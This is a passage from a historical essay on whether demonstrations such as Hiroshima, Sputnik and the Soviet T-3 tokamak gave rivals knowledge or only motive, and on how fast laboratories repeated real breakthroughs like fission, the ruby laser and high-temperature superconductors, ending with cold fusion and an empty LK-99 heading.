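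Heisenberg and Hahn also had a brief version of the argument between Groves and his critics. Heisenberg thought the Soviets had good men, such as the theorist Lev Landau, who could make a bomb too. Hahn answered that the Americans and British were far better at separating uranium, which Heisenberg had just called the whole problem.

### How far to trust the transcripts

In *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (Physics Today, 2022), Ryan Dahn explains why the transcripts have not ended the dispute over what Heisenberg understood during the war. The British wiped and reused the recording discs, so nobody can now hear whether a remark was bitter or joking. They transcribed only what interested them, chiefly technical talk, and all but a few passages survive only in English translation. The speakers were also under strain, and within two days they had agreed on a memorandum about their wartime work.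 The physicist Max von Laue, who was interned with them, later used the word *Lesart* ("version") for their story that they had not really wanted a bomb.

Heisenberg's progress in August 1945 is evidence of the effect of the news only if he had not already understood the bomb. The journalist Thomas Powers has argued that he had, portraying him as a man who kept the bomb from Hitler. Bernstein and Cassidy find the idea absurd. They point out that Heisenberg was talking privately to Hahn, who was openly glad that Germany had failed, and they see no convincing evidence that he had done the calculation before. They doubt that he understood the physics in depth even afterwards. The physicist Hans Bethe agreed in *The German Uranium Project* (2000) that Heisenberg did not know how to do the calculation in 1945, and took this as a sign that he had not worked on bombs during the war.

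Other writers accept Heisenberg's ignorance but differ about its cause. Gottstein (2016) gives the most charitable account. He thinks that Heisenberg refrained from working out a precise figure and was relieved to escape a moral decision. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose traced the problem to a conceptual mistake in 1940. The physicist Amand Lucas follows Rose in Europhysics News (2007) and adds that Heisenberg's estimate was much too high and helped make a German bomb a lower priority, while Frisch and Peierls's was much too low and won the British project top priority. If so, these two wrong estimates had more effect on starting and stopping bomb projects than any demonstration had had by then. However, Hahn's memory of a smaller figure is evidence against a single fixed error.

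Mark Walker, the leading historian of the German project, explains the lack of a German bomb by the expectations of officials and scientists, who thought the war would be short and a bomb would come too late for it. His explanation does not rely on secret resistance. In his 2024 book, he writes that whether the scientists tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) argue in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that they did not try. They say that Germany never started a bomb programme, so none failed, and that nobody in Germany had written the kind of short feasibility study that Frisch and Peierls gave the British.

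Most of these accounts accept that Heisenberg first did the calculation properly in August 1945. His reasons for not doing it sooner remain uncertain, and what he and his colleagues said about their motives after hearing the news is poor evidence.

### A bomb on paper

Two decades later, an American weapons laboratory tested whether a country with limited resources could design a credible nuclear weapon using only public knowledge. The National Security Archive (2025) has documented this test, the Nth Country Experiment, from partly declassified reports. In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, gave the task to the physicists David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

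Dobson and Selden could use open literature and the laboratory's computers. To keep its own experts from giving anything away through their facial expressions, the laboratory required all communication with the supervising committee to be in writing. The organisers had planned on one year, but the experiment took three, ending in the spring of 1967, and used about three person-years of work. Dobson and Selden then briefed officials at government agencies without knowing whether their design was any good. After their last briefing at Livermore, James Frank, the weapons designer who had edited their report, told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of Hiroshima.

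The participants compared themselves with the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, who had more people and more experience but could not be sure that a bomb was possible. The participants listed two advantages they had over those scientists, which were knowing that a bomb was possible and having the large technical literature published since 1945. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the two, because that would have required a second team with the same literature but no knowledge of Hiroshima, and no such physicists existed by 1964. When an official asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, as these three came from the top quarter of American physics doctorates.

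Their success was also only on paper, since experts gave a favourable verdict on a document and nobody built or tested the device. A real country would have needed bomb material, and the report estimated that a reactor and its associated plants would cost about $60 million and take several hundred people to run. The country would also have needed the tacit knowledge of machinists, chemists and explosives workers. Frank told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a weapon, but that most technical people would find it much harder to pass on the understanding behind them. Even with detailed plans of a bomb that had already exploded, Kurchatov needed four years and several hundred thousand people.

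## When does a demonstration supply motive rather than knowledge?

Hiroshima gave Stalin knowledge and motive at the same moment, so their effects are hard to separate. The first satellites are an easier case, because American officials had believed for years that a satellite was possible. The Soviet Union put Sputnik 1 into orbit on 4 October 1957, and the United States followed with Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958. The Americans learned almost nothing from Sputnik about whether a satellite could fly, so the gap of only 119 days is weaker support for the power of an existence proof than it appears.

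### A satellite that officials thought possible

*How America Chose Not To Beat Sputnik Into Space*, in Invention & Technology, recounts that in May 1946 analysts at RAND, a new research organisation specialising in weapons studies, issued a report on launching a 500-pound satellite. Two years later an official panel under Walter MacNair of Bell Laboratories judged that a satellite was clearly feasible, but that nobody had yet found a use that would justify the cost. In the search model, p was already high but V was low.

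V rose once scientists began planning the International Geophysical Year, a joint research programme running from July 1957 to December 1958. A policy paper of May 1955, attached to the National Security Council's *Implications of the Soviet Earth Satellite for U. S. Security* (1957), proposed launching an American satellite as part of the Year. Its drafters believed that the United States could orbit five to ten pounds by adapting existing rocket parts, probably in 1957 or 1958, for about $20 million. They also expected that the first nation to orbit a satellite would gain considerable prestige. The White House announced the satellite programme on 29 July 1955.

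A committee under the engineer Homer Stewart then had to choose a rocket. According to NASA's *Selecting a Satellite Plan*, the committee members agreed that they could get "anything" into orbit in time, but argued about whose design to use. The Army proposed using its Redstone missile with clusters of small rockets on top to launch a satellite that would at first weigh only five pounds. The Navy proposed a forty-pound satellite with scientific instruments, on a launcher that still needed much development. Three members preferred the Navy's plan and two preferred the Army's. Another two, who said they were not missile experts, joined the majority. An eighth was ill that day and, according to rumour, would have voted for the Army. The Navy's plan became Project Vanguard.

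Invention & Technology gives a more political explanation. The government wanted a harmless scientific satellite to establish the right to fly over other countries, so that spy satellites could follow. A research rocket suited that purpose better than a missile from Wernher von Braun, who led the Army's rocket team and had built the V-2 for Nazi Germany. Stewart later admitted that some members had disliked using a booster descended from a Nazi weapon, but said this had little effect on the decision. Neither account attributes the Army's loss to a belief that a satellite was impossible.

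Von Braun kept building rockets for the Army. On 20 September 1956 his team launched a Jupiter-C, a lengthened Redstone with upper stages, which reached an altitude of 682 miles and travelled 3,335 miles. His commander, Major General John Medaris, had phoned beforehand and ordered him to check in person that the fourth stage was a dummy, because a live one might have gone into orbit. An almost identical rocket launched Explorer 1 sixteen months later.

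### What the 119 days measure

The Defense Department twice refused requests from Medaris and his colleagues to prepare a satellite as a backup to Vanguard, according to NASA's *From Sputnik I to TV-3*. In the summer of 1957, after a successful test, Medaris put the remaining Jupiter-Cs aside and wrote to the Army's head of research that "one satellite shot could be attempted on four months' notice". Explorer launched 119 days after Sputnik, just under four months. Medaris had made his estimate before anyone had launched a satellite, so there is no sign that seeing Sputnik fly made the work go faster.

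After Sputnik, Medaris had von Braun's team take a rocket out of storage almost at once, without authority, and thought he would have to hide the cost if permission never came. The Army received permission and $3.5 million on 8 November 1957, and Explorer 1 flew 84 days later. Von Braun had first proposed the launcher in 1954 and had already flown most of it before the approval, so the popular story that the Army built it in three months counts only the time after approval.

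Vanguard is a useful comparison because it had permission all along. Before Sputnik, its managers planned to launch a small test sphere in December 1957 and the first fully instrumented satellite in March 1958. Sputnik put them under great pressure. The December rocket rose about four feet, sank back and exploded. There had been no time to add a protective coating that an engineer wanted inside the second-stage engine, though that did not cause the failure. The next rocket broke up in February. NASA's *Success-and After* records that a Vanguard put a test sphere into orbit on 17 March 1958. Despite the hurry, this was no earlier than the original plan had called for.

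These dates suggest that Sputnik saved the Americans roughly six weeks. If the Army had not launched and Vanguard had flown when it did, the first American satellite would have gone up 164 days after Sputnik instead of 119. The saving could be larger, because Vanguard might have flown later without the rush, or close to zero, because the December explosion might have won the Army its permission anyway. Any time Sputnik saved came from getting a finished rocket cleared for launch.

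American engineers' doubts were about particular rockets. Medaris thought Vanguard's chance of reaching orbit in time was a "ridiculous gamble", and Stewart himself had voted against the Navy's design because its margins for error were so narrow. They could not learn from a Soviet satellite on a Soviet rocket whether Vanguard's engines would work.

### What Sputnik changed

The US government learned more about the Soviet Union than about satellites from Sputnik. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, said on 10 October that the launch was no surprise, according to minutes of the National Security Council (1957). His analysts had estimated in November 1956 that the Soviets would be able to launch a satellite at any time after November 1957. Donald Quarles, a senior defence official, added that the Soviets were more skilled in long-range rocketry than the Americans had thought. This was important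 militarily, but it had no bearing on whether the Army's rocket could reach orbit.

Officials had misjudged the public. They had known since 1955 that coming second might damage the country's prestige, and had accepted the risk. Eisenhower (1957), in *Statement by the President Summarizing Facts in the Development of an Earth Satellite*, conceded that merging the project with military work "could have produced an orbiting United States satellite before now", though to the detriment of science and missiles. The next day he asked the council to stand by the existing plan. But on 8 October he had already told his outgoing defence secretary to have the Army prepare its Redstone as a backup.

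Eisenhower's order of 8 October took a month to reach the Army. On 3 November, before it arrived, the Soviets launched Sputnik 2, which weighed over half a ton and carried a dog. Invention & Technology treats this second launch as the reason for the change of policy, but Eisenhower had already acted. The delay in passing on his order suggests that others felt less urgency until then.

Funding and priority changed as well. For almost two years Vanguard had depended on the defence secretary's emergency fund, and money took two or three months to arrive after each request. John Hagen, its director, told senators that with higher priority, and the "men, materials, funds" that go with it, the United States would quite likely have been first. By 1959 both satellite programmes were on the national priority list and needed to be removed from it, according to the Office of the Historian's *Briefing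 Note for May 13 NSC Meeting*. Sputnik also helped persuade the Pentagon to keep two competing missiles, Thor and Jupiter, which a committee had been trying to choose between. A year after the launch, the United States had a civilian space agency, NASA.

Sputnik did supply one useful piece of legal knowledge. It had flown over practically every nation on earth and so far nobody had protested, which Quarles told the council was "very helpful". The lack of protest weakened the case for keeping the Army's missile out of the programme and may have made permission easier to give, but it does not appear as a reason for turning to the Army in either Eisenhower's statement or the minutes.

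A rival can gain motive without any demonstration. Before the Americans had orbited anything, Sergei Korolev, the chief Soviet rocket designer, used their announced plans to win Nikita Khrushchev's support for a Soviet satellite, according to NASA's *Announcement of first artificial satellite*. One of his arguments was that he had a good chance of being first, because the Americans had chosen to build a new rocket while his was already well along.

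### The tokamak

Eleven years after Sputnik, a Soviet fusion experiment led Western physicists to change what they were building. Fusion releases energy when the nuclei of light atoms merge. In a reactor, this requires a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have separated into charged particles. Magnetic fields can keep the plasma away from the walls, but physicists in the 1960s disagreed about the best shape for the field. The laboratory at Princeton had concentrated on the stellarator, in which outside coils twist the field. The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow preferred the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped device that gets part of its field from a strong current in the plasma itself.

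The Kurchatov team presented results from its T-3 tokamak at a conference near Novosibirsk, held from 1 to 7 August 1968 according to *August 1968* by ITER, the international fusion project. ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* gives the figures the team reported: a temperature of 10 million degrees and a plasma confinement time of more than ten milliseconds, an order of magnitude better than any other fusion machine. Many physicists found this hard to believe.

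In 1969 five scientists from Culham Laboratory in England went to Moscow to measure the plasma themselves. They used Thomson scattering, which means shining a laser into the plasma and measuring how widely the wavelengths of the scattered light spread. Faster electrons spread the wavelengths more, so the spread gives the electron temperature. The UK Atomic Energy Authority's *Mission to Moscow* puts the result at around 10 million °C. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3*, published in Nature that November, reports a range from 100 to 1,000 electronvolts, or about 1.2 to 11.6 million degrees, so the 10 million figure is near the top of what the visitors measured. Their readings agreed with those from other techniques wherever they could compare them directly.

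Princeton then converted its main stellarator, the Model C, into a tokamak. According to *Harold Furth*, a tribute to the physicist who led the change, the conversion took six months and the new machine confirmed the Soviet results within another six. *Princeton's Symmetrical Tokamak from Proposal to Plasma in 8 Months* (Bushnell, Grove and Joyce, 1971), which counts from the proposal, describes the structural changes needed to turn a racetrack-shaped machine into a circular one.

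The machine ran from 1970 to 1974, according to Fusion Energy Base's *ST*. If it took eight months from proposal to plasma, the proposal can't date from much before May 1969, about nine months after the Novosibirsk conference. Princeton could have had its tokamak running by the spring of 1969 if it had believed the Soviet figures when it first heard them. The laboratory's speed once it started suggests that doubt caused much of the delay, though ordinary planning may have caused part of it.

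Princeton already had the equipment and knew of the idea. It had run a tokamak in 1956, the Model B-640 described by Fusion Energy Base, though nobody recognised at the time that its magnetic arrangement made it one. When Furth reviewed possible experiments after arriving in 1967, tokamaks belonged to the class of symmetrical machines that his group favoured, but Princeton built two others of that class. It was like the firm with sixteen approaches to test, and it learned from T-3 which one to try next.

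T-3 was much more than a bare existence proof, however. Fusion research had been open for ten years, and Furth had spent part of 1965 and 1966 working with Soviet physicists at a workshop in Italy, so Princeton could learn how a tokamak worked as well as how hot it got. T-3 also did not settle whether fusion power was feasible, because theories of the time predicted that confinement would collapse as the plasma neared reactor temperature. A larger Princeton tokamak resolved that particular worry only in 1978, when its plasma passed 60 million degrees.

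### Telling motive from knowledge

A rival that had already budgeted for a project and only sped up after a demonstration was probably responding to a new motive, whereas one that also switched to the leader's method, as Princeton did, had probably learned which approach to pursue.

If a project had no budget before the demonstration, the reasons for refusing one may survive, and they can help show whether the demonstration supplied motive or knowledge. The 1948 panel rejected satellites because they weren't worth the cost, so a later change of mind would suggest a new motive. Heisenberg had skipped his bomb calculation for a technical reason, so his sudden interest in it at Farm Hall suggests that he had learned something new about whether a bomb could work.

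A change of method shows that a demonstration supplied knowledge only if the news removed a technical doubt that had stood in the way. The United States had a satellite budget before Sputnik, but afterwards it also changed its method, turning to a military missile to launch Explorer 1, as the Soviets had done. Dulles told the council that combining the satellite and missile programmes helped to explain Soviet speed. But the Army had been proposing a missile since 1954, and the Defense Department had turned it down for reasons of policy, so Sputnik supplied motive rather than knowledge. Princeton, by contrast, had passed over the tokamak when it had no good evidence that one would outperform its own machines.

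A change of pace after a demonstration can also mislead. In the search model, a firm that becomes certain of success may hire a second team, and the Americans added one in November 1957. A historian who didn't know about the 1955 policy paper and the 1956 flight might reasonably conclude that Sputnik had convinced them a satellite was possible.

The evidence a rival waited for also helps show whether a demonstration supplied motive or knowledge. Princeton acted after a British team had measured the plasma temperature in Moscow. Medaris started work within days of Sputnik, knowing very little about the rocket that had launched it, because he had his own rocket and didn't need to know how the Soviets had done it.

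## How fast do laboratories repeat a real breakthrough?

News of a breakthrough often sets off a replication rush, a burst of attempts to repeat the announced result. Fission, the ruby laser and high-temperature superconductivity each started one, and all three were genuine, unlike cold fusion in 1989 or the supposed superconductor LK-99 in 2023. Even when the result is real, the time needed to repeat it varies. In January 1939 a physicist at Berkeley confirmed nuclear fission on the same day he received the details, while Princeton took eight months to go from proposing a tokamak to running one. The Berkeley physicist already had the equipment he needed.

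### Nuclear fission, 1939

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy. In *Bringing the news of fission to America*, Stuewer (1985) uses letters to reconstruct what happened next. Hahn told Lise Meitner, a longtime colleague who had escaped to Sweden, that the results were "perhaps physically absurd". Over Christmas she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and that the pieces would fly apart with about 200 million electronvolts of energy.

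That energy made the idea easy to check. A charged particle knocks electrons loose as it passes through a gas, and nuclear laboratories could already record the resulting electrical pulse. Fragments of a split nucleus would make far bigger pulses than the particles uranium normally gives off. After his colleague George Placzek questioned the idea, Frisch set up the experiment in Copenhagen. He saw the bigger pulses on 13 January, six days after Hahn and Strassmann's paper reached the city.

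Niels Bohr was sailing to New York with news of fission. He had promised Frisch to keep quiet until Frisch and Meitner's own note was in press, but he forgot to mention the promise to his travelling companion, Léon Rosenfeld, who described the discovery to a Princeton physics club on the evening they landed, 16 January. Visitors took the story to Columbia University, where physicists detected the fragments on 25 January. Bohr and Enrico Fermi discussed the discovery at a conference in Washington the next day, and groups at Johns Hopkins and the Carnegie Institution confirmed it on 28 January. Luis Alvarez, a physicist at Berkeley, read about it in a newspaper and telegraphed for details. He received them on the morning of 31 January and saw the pulses from fission that afternoon. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie had published his own confirmation on 30 January, according to Atomic Archive's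 *Bohr's Trip to America*.

The first American groups didn't know that Frisch had already done the experiment. He had waited almost a week before writing to Bohr, because he "did not think my experiment so terribly important", and his letter took eleven days to arrive.

Rivals therefore needed only a reason to look for the pulses, not news that anyone had seen them. Bohr's obstacle, like Galileo's, was that the right idea hadn't occurred to him. In 1936 he had supposed that hitting a heavy nucleus harder would knock out more and more particles until the nucleus exploded. When Frisch explained fission to him, he agreed within five minutes and was astonished that he hadn't thought of it himself.

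### The ruby laser, 1960

A laser produces intense light of a nearly pure colour by making excited atoms release their energy in step. Charles Townes and Arthur Schawlow published the principles in December 1958, and several groups set out to build a laser. The Pentagon gave TRG, a small defence contractor, $999,000 to do so. The hard part was finding a suitable material and a way to excite its atoms.

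Schawlow, who worked at Bell Labs, told a conference in September 1959 that pink ruby was unsuitable for a laser. A ruby laser works only if more than half of the crystal's chromium atoms are excited at once, and he believed that ruby wasted most of the energy put into it. His colleagues found in December that ruby was efficient, but nobody at Bell had built a pink ruby laser by the following summer. At Hughes Research Laboratories in California, Theodore Maiman had measured ruby's efficiency himself. According to Hecht's *The Discovery of the Laser*, Maiman calculated that even the brightest arc lamp would barely keep a ruby laser running, so he settled for short pulses and used a photographer's flashlamp. His laser worked on 16 May 1960.

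A leading journal rejected Maiman's paper, and Hughes announced the laser at a press conference on 7 July, a month before his short note appeared in *Nature*. Rivals had to rely on newspapers at first. Reporters wrote that the laser used ruby, but the photograph showed a long rod inside a large coiled lamp, whereas Maiman's first laser had used a stubby ruby in a smaller lamp. At Columbia, Isaac Abella refused to believe that ruby could work until a reporter told him by telephone that Maiman had used a flashlamp.

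According to Hecht, TRG had its own ruby laser within three weeks, working from press reports. Bell Labs was close behind, as three of its veterans recount in *Bell Labs and the ruby laser* (Nelson, Collins and Kaiser, 2010). The lab's laser researchers met to discuss the news. One flatly disbelieved it, Schawlow was willing to accept it, and the meeting ended without a decision. Donald Nelson decided to find out by building a ruby laser, and that afternoon he ordered a lamp like the one in the press picture.

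He and a colleague borrowed a ruby rod from another group. The laboratory's expert was too busy to grind the ends parallel, so a technician did it with a hand-held jig. Their first reflector, a silvered glass cylinder, fell apart when they fired the lamp, so they replaced the silver with white powder packed between two cylinders. Nelson left for his sister's wedding and came back on 1 August, 25 days after the press conference, to find the others firing the laser "in gleeful spirits". The red output rose sharply above a certain lamp energy.

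Nelson and colleagues write that they could never have reproduced Maiman's results from his first papers, which described the ruby only as "of 1-cm. dimensions". The misleading photograph was more useful to them, because a long rod also makes a laser and produces a narrower beam. But Schawlow, at Bell, also had a preprint from Maiman, and Hecht points out in a letter to Physics Today (2010) that another Bell physicist, Amnon Yariv, visited Maiman soon after the press conference and told his manager that the laser was real. It isn't clear whether he did so before 1 August. Because Bell had this other information, TRG is a better example of copying from a newspaper.

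Maiman's news brought Bell's first laser forward by about four and a half months, assuming that a different Bell team would still have finished its helium-neon laser when it did. That team had started well before Maiman's success and ran its laser on 12 December 1960. Bell saved time by learning which approach worked, since it was already paying several teams to build lasers. IBM gained in the same way. Two of its researchers had been struggling with elaborately shaped crystals of another material. They then bought flashlamps, had the crystals cut into rods, and soon had two new kinds of laser.

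### High-temperature superconductors, 1986–87

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only when it is very cold. In 1986 the record temperature was still 23.3 kelvin, or degrees above absolute zero, set in 1973. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller had been searching among metal oxides at IBM's Zurich laboratory since 1983. In *Perovskite-Type Oxides* (1987), they recall that after two years of failures they wondered whether their target existed at all. Late in 1985 Bednorz read a French paper on an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper that had been studied as a catalyst. He made his own samples in a day. When he measured them in January 1986, the resistance dropped suddenly at 11 kelvin, and within two weeks the pair had made the drop begin at 35 kelvin.

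Their paper reached a German journal in April and appeared in September under a title that began with the word "Possible". They were cautious because they were still waiting for the instrument they needed to check that the material expelled a magnetic field, as a superconductor must. Physicists had also seen many earlier claims of this kind fail. Gwynne (1987), in *Early Citations Mark 1987 Nobel*, found that other authors had cited the paper just once by the end of 1986.

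Two groups, Shoji Tanaka's in Tokyo and Paul Chu's in Houston, did take it seriously. Both repeated the work after reading the paper and presented their results at a meeting in Boston on 5 December, according to Physics Today's *Bednorz and Müller Win Nobel Prize for New Superconducting Materials* (1987). Bednorz and Müller had learned of the Tokyo result from a Japanese newspaper a week earlier. So a material that took a day to make went without public confirmation for two to three months after publication. Inattention and doubt probably caused most of that delay, because progress sped up greatly once two laboratories had confirmed the result. Before the end of December, several groups had reached about 40 kelvin by replacing the barium with strontium.

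Followers also set the next record. Maw-Kuen Wu's group at the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) had been studying metal alloys for NASA, which let them change subject. Working with Chu, they replaced lanthanum with yttrium and found superconductivity at 93 kelvin, warm enough for liquid nitrogen, a far cheaper coolant than liquid helium. According to UAH, they made the discovery six weeks after starting work on oxides in December 1986. Chu (2026) recalls in *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of HTS* that the discovery went "against all theoretical predictions and prevailing beliefs of the time".

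Bednorz had come close to the same compound during the early search, when he tried yttrium with nickel instead of copper. After the discovery, IBM "proceeded cautiously", as one of its research directors told Physics Today, and took time to make sure it understood the magnetic measurements. The Zurich pair were ahead because they had picked the right family of materials, and publishing revealed that choice to other laboratories. Anyone with a furnace and a supply of liquid helium could then swap in a neighbouring element and test the result.

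Chu's announcement of the new record came close to a bare existence proof, because on 16 February 1987 he reported superconductivity above 90 kelvin in an oxide but withheld its composition for two weeks. In the last week of February, Chinese and Japanese physicists announced that they had independently passed 90 kelvin. Chu's news may have helped them, or they may have been days away already, since laboratories around the world were working through the same family of oxides. The dates fit either explanation. Once the recipe was out, dozens of groups repeated the result, and isolating the compound responsible took only a few days.

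### The TEA laser

Ten years after TRG copied a laser from press reports, laboratories were failing to copy another one even with scientific papers about it. The sociologist Harry Collins investigated why in *The TEA Set* (1974), which follows the spread of the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser, a type that uses carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. Denser gas makes the laser more powerful, but an electric current through it tends to collapse into a spark. A Canadian defence laboratory that Collins calls "Origin" solved this in 1968 by sending the current across the tube instead of along it, in pulses too short for a spark to form. The work stayed secret for two years. Most British scientists first heard of it from a short item in *New Scientist* in January 1970, and the first journal article followed in June.

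In the summer of 1971, Collins set out to find every British laboratory that had built a TEA laser or was trying to. He asked each one for the names of others and arrived at seven. He looked for more by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checking grant applications and searching for papers that cited the original work, but found none. He interviewed members of all seven laboratories in depth, and later those of five in North America that had helped to pass on the technique. The laser suited his study because he could tell whether a laboratory had acquired the knowledge by whether its laser worked.

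Nobody he spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. The successful laboratories had all learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. Visitors often had to call afterwards or come back. Two of the people he interviewed had tried to learn from somebody who had "all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

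Some of what they lacked was tacit knowledge. The experts did not fully understand their own lasers, so they could not say which details mattered. In one case, success depended on an electrical property of a transformer that its builders thought insignificant, and a scientist from Origin noticed this only because of his experience. In another, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. One laboratory found this impossible. A second filed the shapes roughly by hand, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well. Collins estimated that sharing this discovery could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000, when the equipment for a whole laser cost between £500 and £2,000.

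Collins's later paper *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) links tacit knowledge to belief. It describes a Moscow group that reported around 1980 that sapphire crystals vibrate for an exceptionally long time after being struck. Western laboratories did not match the measurement until 1999, when physicists at Glasgow did so while working with a Russian visitor. They learned from him to hang the crystal on fine silk, grease the thread with lard or with oil from behind the ear, and keep making tiny adjustments for days. The Russians had written in a book that grease was important, but no one could put the right amount into words.

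Collins argues that the surer scientists are that a result is genuine, the longer they will keep trying to repeat it. A physicist told him that nobody would believe in the helium-neon laser without knowing that it could work, because it takes so much patience to start: "Once you know it will go you can do it." The search model likewise holds that an existence proof saves time by keeping researchers from abandoning a project. But confidence alone was not enough for the Glasgow group. A week in Moscow in 1998 convinced them that the result was real, and they still failed to repeat it for almost another year.

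### How far the TEA laser generalises

Collins warned that the laboratories he studied were not typical. Their field was so new that scientists had not learned the relevant skills in their training, as they would have in an established field. This may explain much of the contrast with Bell Labs, where the staff already had the tacit knowledge they needed to build their laser before they heard the news. They could grind crystals and knew more about ruby than almost anyone.

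The failures are also limited evidence that the missing knowledge could not be written down, because scientists chose to leave some of it out. Origin published its early articles mainly to claim priority, and a member of the laboratory admitted that an article never contains enough for others to repeat the work. In person, some scientists answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The knowledge about the banister rail, for example, would have fitted into one sentence. A later article did give scale drawings and part numbers, though the first American laboratory to try it began by telephoning the authors.

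Contact was not always essential, either. Collins mentions in a footnote that one British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind Origin with an advanced version of the laser, and he accepts that a group might reinvent the device without reading about it. Most of the laboratories he studied could also telephone for help, so they had little reason to spend years working from papers alone.

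Other sociologists have objected to the idea of tacit knowledge. Pinch (2013) questions whether some of Collins's examples support his conclusions. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, proposes studying how people use the notion in disputes, for example to protect a profession's independence, instead of treating tacit knowledge as something they possess. Scientists do have an interest in calling their skill impossible to write down, but that can't explain why the British group that built what looked like an exact copy of a working TEA laser could not get it to run and gave up.

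### What made repetition fast

| Announcement | What rivals had to go on | Time to repeat | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | The effect and what to measure | Six days in Copenhagen, hours at Berkeley | Slow news |
| Ruby laser, 1960 | Material, type of lamp, a misleading photograph | About three weeks | Finding and fixing parts |
| 35-kelvin superconductor, 1986 | Ingredients and method | Two to three months | Inattention and doubt |
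| 93-kelvin superconductor, 1987 | Temperature, then the composition | Days once the composition was out | Composition withheld |
| TEA laser, 1970 | Principle and partial designs | No success from papers alone after 18 months | Unwritten skill, rivalry |
| Sapphire measurement, about 1980 | Published method | About 20 years | Unwritten skill, doubt |

The times are measured from different starting points, such as the arrival of a journal or a press conference, so only large differences mean much. The fastest laboratories were quick partly because the equipment already existed. Berkeley could test for fission in an afternoon because it had a nuclear laboratory, and Bell could borrow a ruby. But equipment was not enough to copy the TEA laser, even though it was cheap and used instruments that any laser laboratory owned.

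Laboratories could repeat a breakthrough faster when the recipe was simple, and especially when it tolerated error. The ruby laser worked even with hand-ground ends and the wrong shape of rod. Bednorz and Müller's first superconductor samples were a mixture of at least two compounds, yet their resistance still fell. By contrast, a TEA laser could fail because of a detail nobody had thought to mention.

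It also helped when a laboratory could easily check whether it had succeeded, and could learn from failure. A physicist looking for fission either saw huge pulses or didn't, and when Bell's reflector fell apart, everyone could see what to replace. With sapphire, by contrast, a low reading could mean a bad crystal, a bad thread or too little grease. The Glasgow group once spent three weeks trying twenty ways to suspend a crystal they had received from Moscow, before the Russians checked their notebooks and found that it had never been as good as they had said.

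## What happens when a demonstration is false or disbelieved?

In the first weeks after an announcement, rivals often can't tell a real breakthrough from a mistake. They still have to decide how much work to put into pursuing it, and they risk wasting that work on a false claim or missing a real advance.

### Cold fusion, 1989

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a glass jar. They had passed a current between metal electrodes in heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. They said the jar gave off more heat than chemical reactions could explain. According to *Whatever Happened to Cold Fusion?* (Goodstein, 1994), they went to the press because they feared that Steven Jones, a physicist at a nearby university, would announce first.

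Nuclear physicists had strong reasons for doubt. Goodstein explains that deuterium nuclei at their normal spacing fuse too rarely to produce the heat, by 40 or 50 powers of ten. Fusion on that scale should also have released enough neutrons to kill both chemists. The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), a report to the US Department of Energy, notes that Pons and Fleischmann claimed a billion times fewer neutrons than their heat required. But the equipment was simple and success could mean cheap energy for the whole world, so within hours scientists began trying to repeat the experiment.

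At the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), two young chemists started the next morning with some spare palladium wire and a $60 bottle of heavy water. Their supervisor, Nathan Lewis, gave them one day, but the work took a month and a half and at its peak occupied about 20 people, according to *Quest for Fusion* (Engineering & Science, 1989). They spent the first week guessing which chemical Pons and Fleischmann had dissolved in the water, and were wrong several times before they received a much-faxed copy of the Utah paper. On 19 April they heard that the electrodes had to be cast, so they stayed up melting palladium, but later learned that the rumour was false. Finally they built a replica of the Utah cell from newspaper photographs, using Pons's finger for scale.

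Other laboratories announced success much sooner. On 10 April a group at Texas A&M University reported excess heat, and one at Georgia Tech reported neutrons. Georgia Tech withdrew its claim three days later, after finding that its neutron detector responded to heat. In Italy, Francesco Scaramuzzi's group recorded bursts of neutrons from titanium shavings in deuterium gas. Goodstein, a friend of his, recalls that Scaramuzzi's agency had gone four months without funding. The agency put him in front of the press between two government ministers, and within days parliament had approved the money.

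The Caltech group had false alarms too. A Geiger counter near one cell was picking up the radium paint on a researcher's watch, and a faulty connector produced a "burst of neutrons". The group checked before announcing anything, but laboratories that checked had less to tell reporters. Douglas Morrison, a physicist at the European laboratory CERN, noticed that Western Europeans reported failure, while everyone who spoke up in the Soviet Union or China reported success. Some laboratories there had presumably failed and kept quiet, so the number of announced confirmations was a poor guide to whether the effect was real.

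Lewis and his colleagues never found excess heat or radiation, though they ran one cell for more than 450 hours. He and the theorist Steven Koonin presented the case against cold fusion to the American Physical Society on 1 May, a little more than five weeks after the press conference, and Goodstein considers that the matter was over that evening. The government's panel reached its view in a draft that July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*, and in November it advised against any special funding. It estimated that Americans had already spent "several tens of millions of dollars" on experiments.

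Believers in cold fusion kept working on it for years. Voss (1999), in *Whatever happened to cold fusion?*, reports that a laboratory in France funded by a Toyota subsidiary spent about £12 million before it closed in 1998, and that worldwide spending, including salaries and equipment, may have reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

### LK-99, 2023

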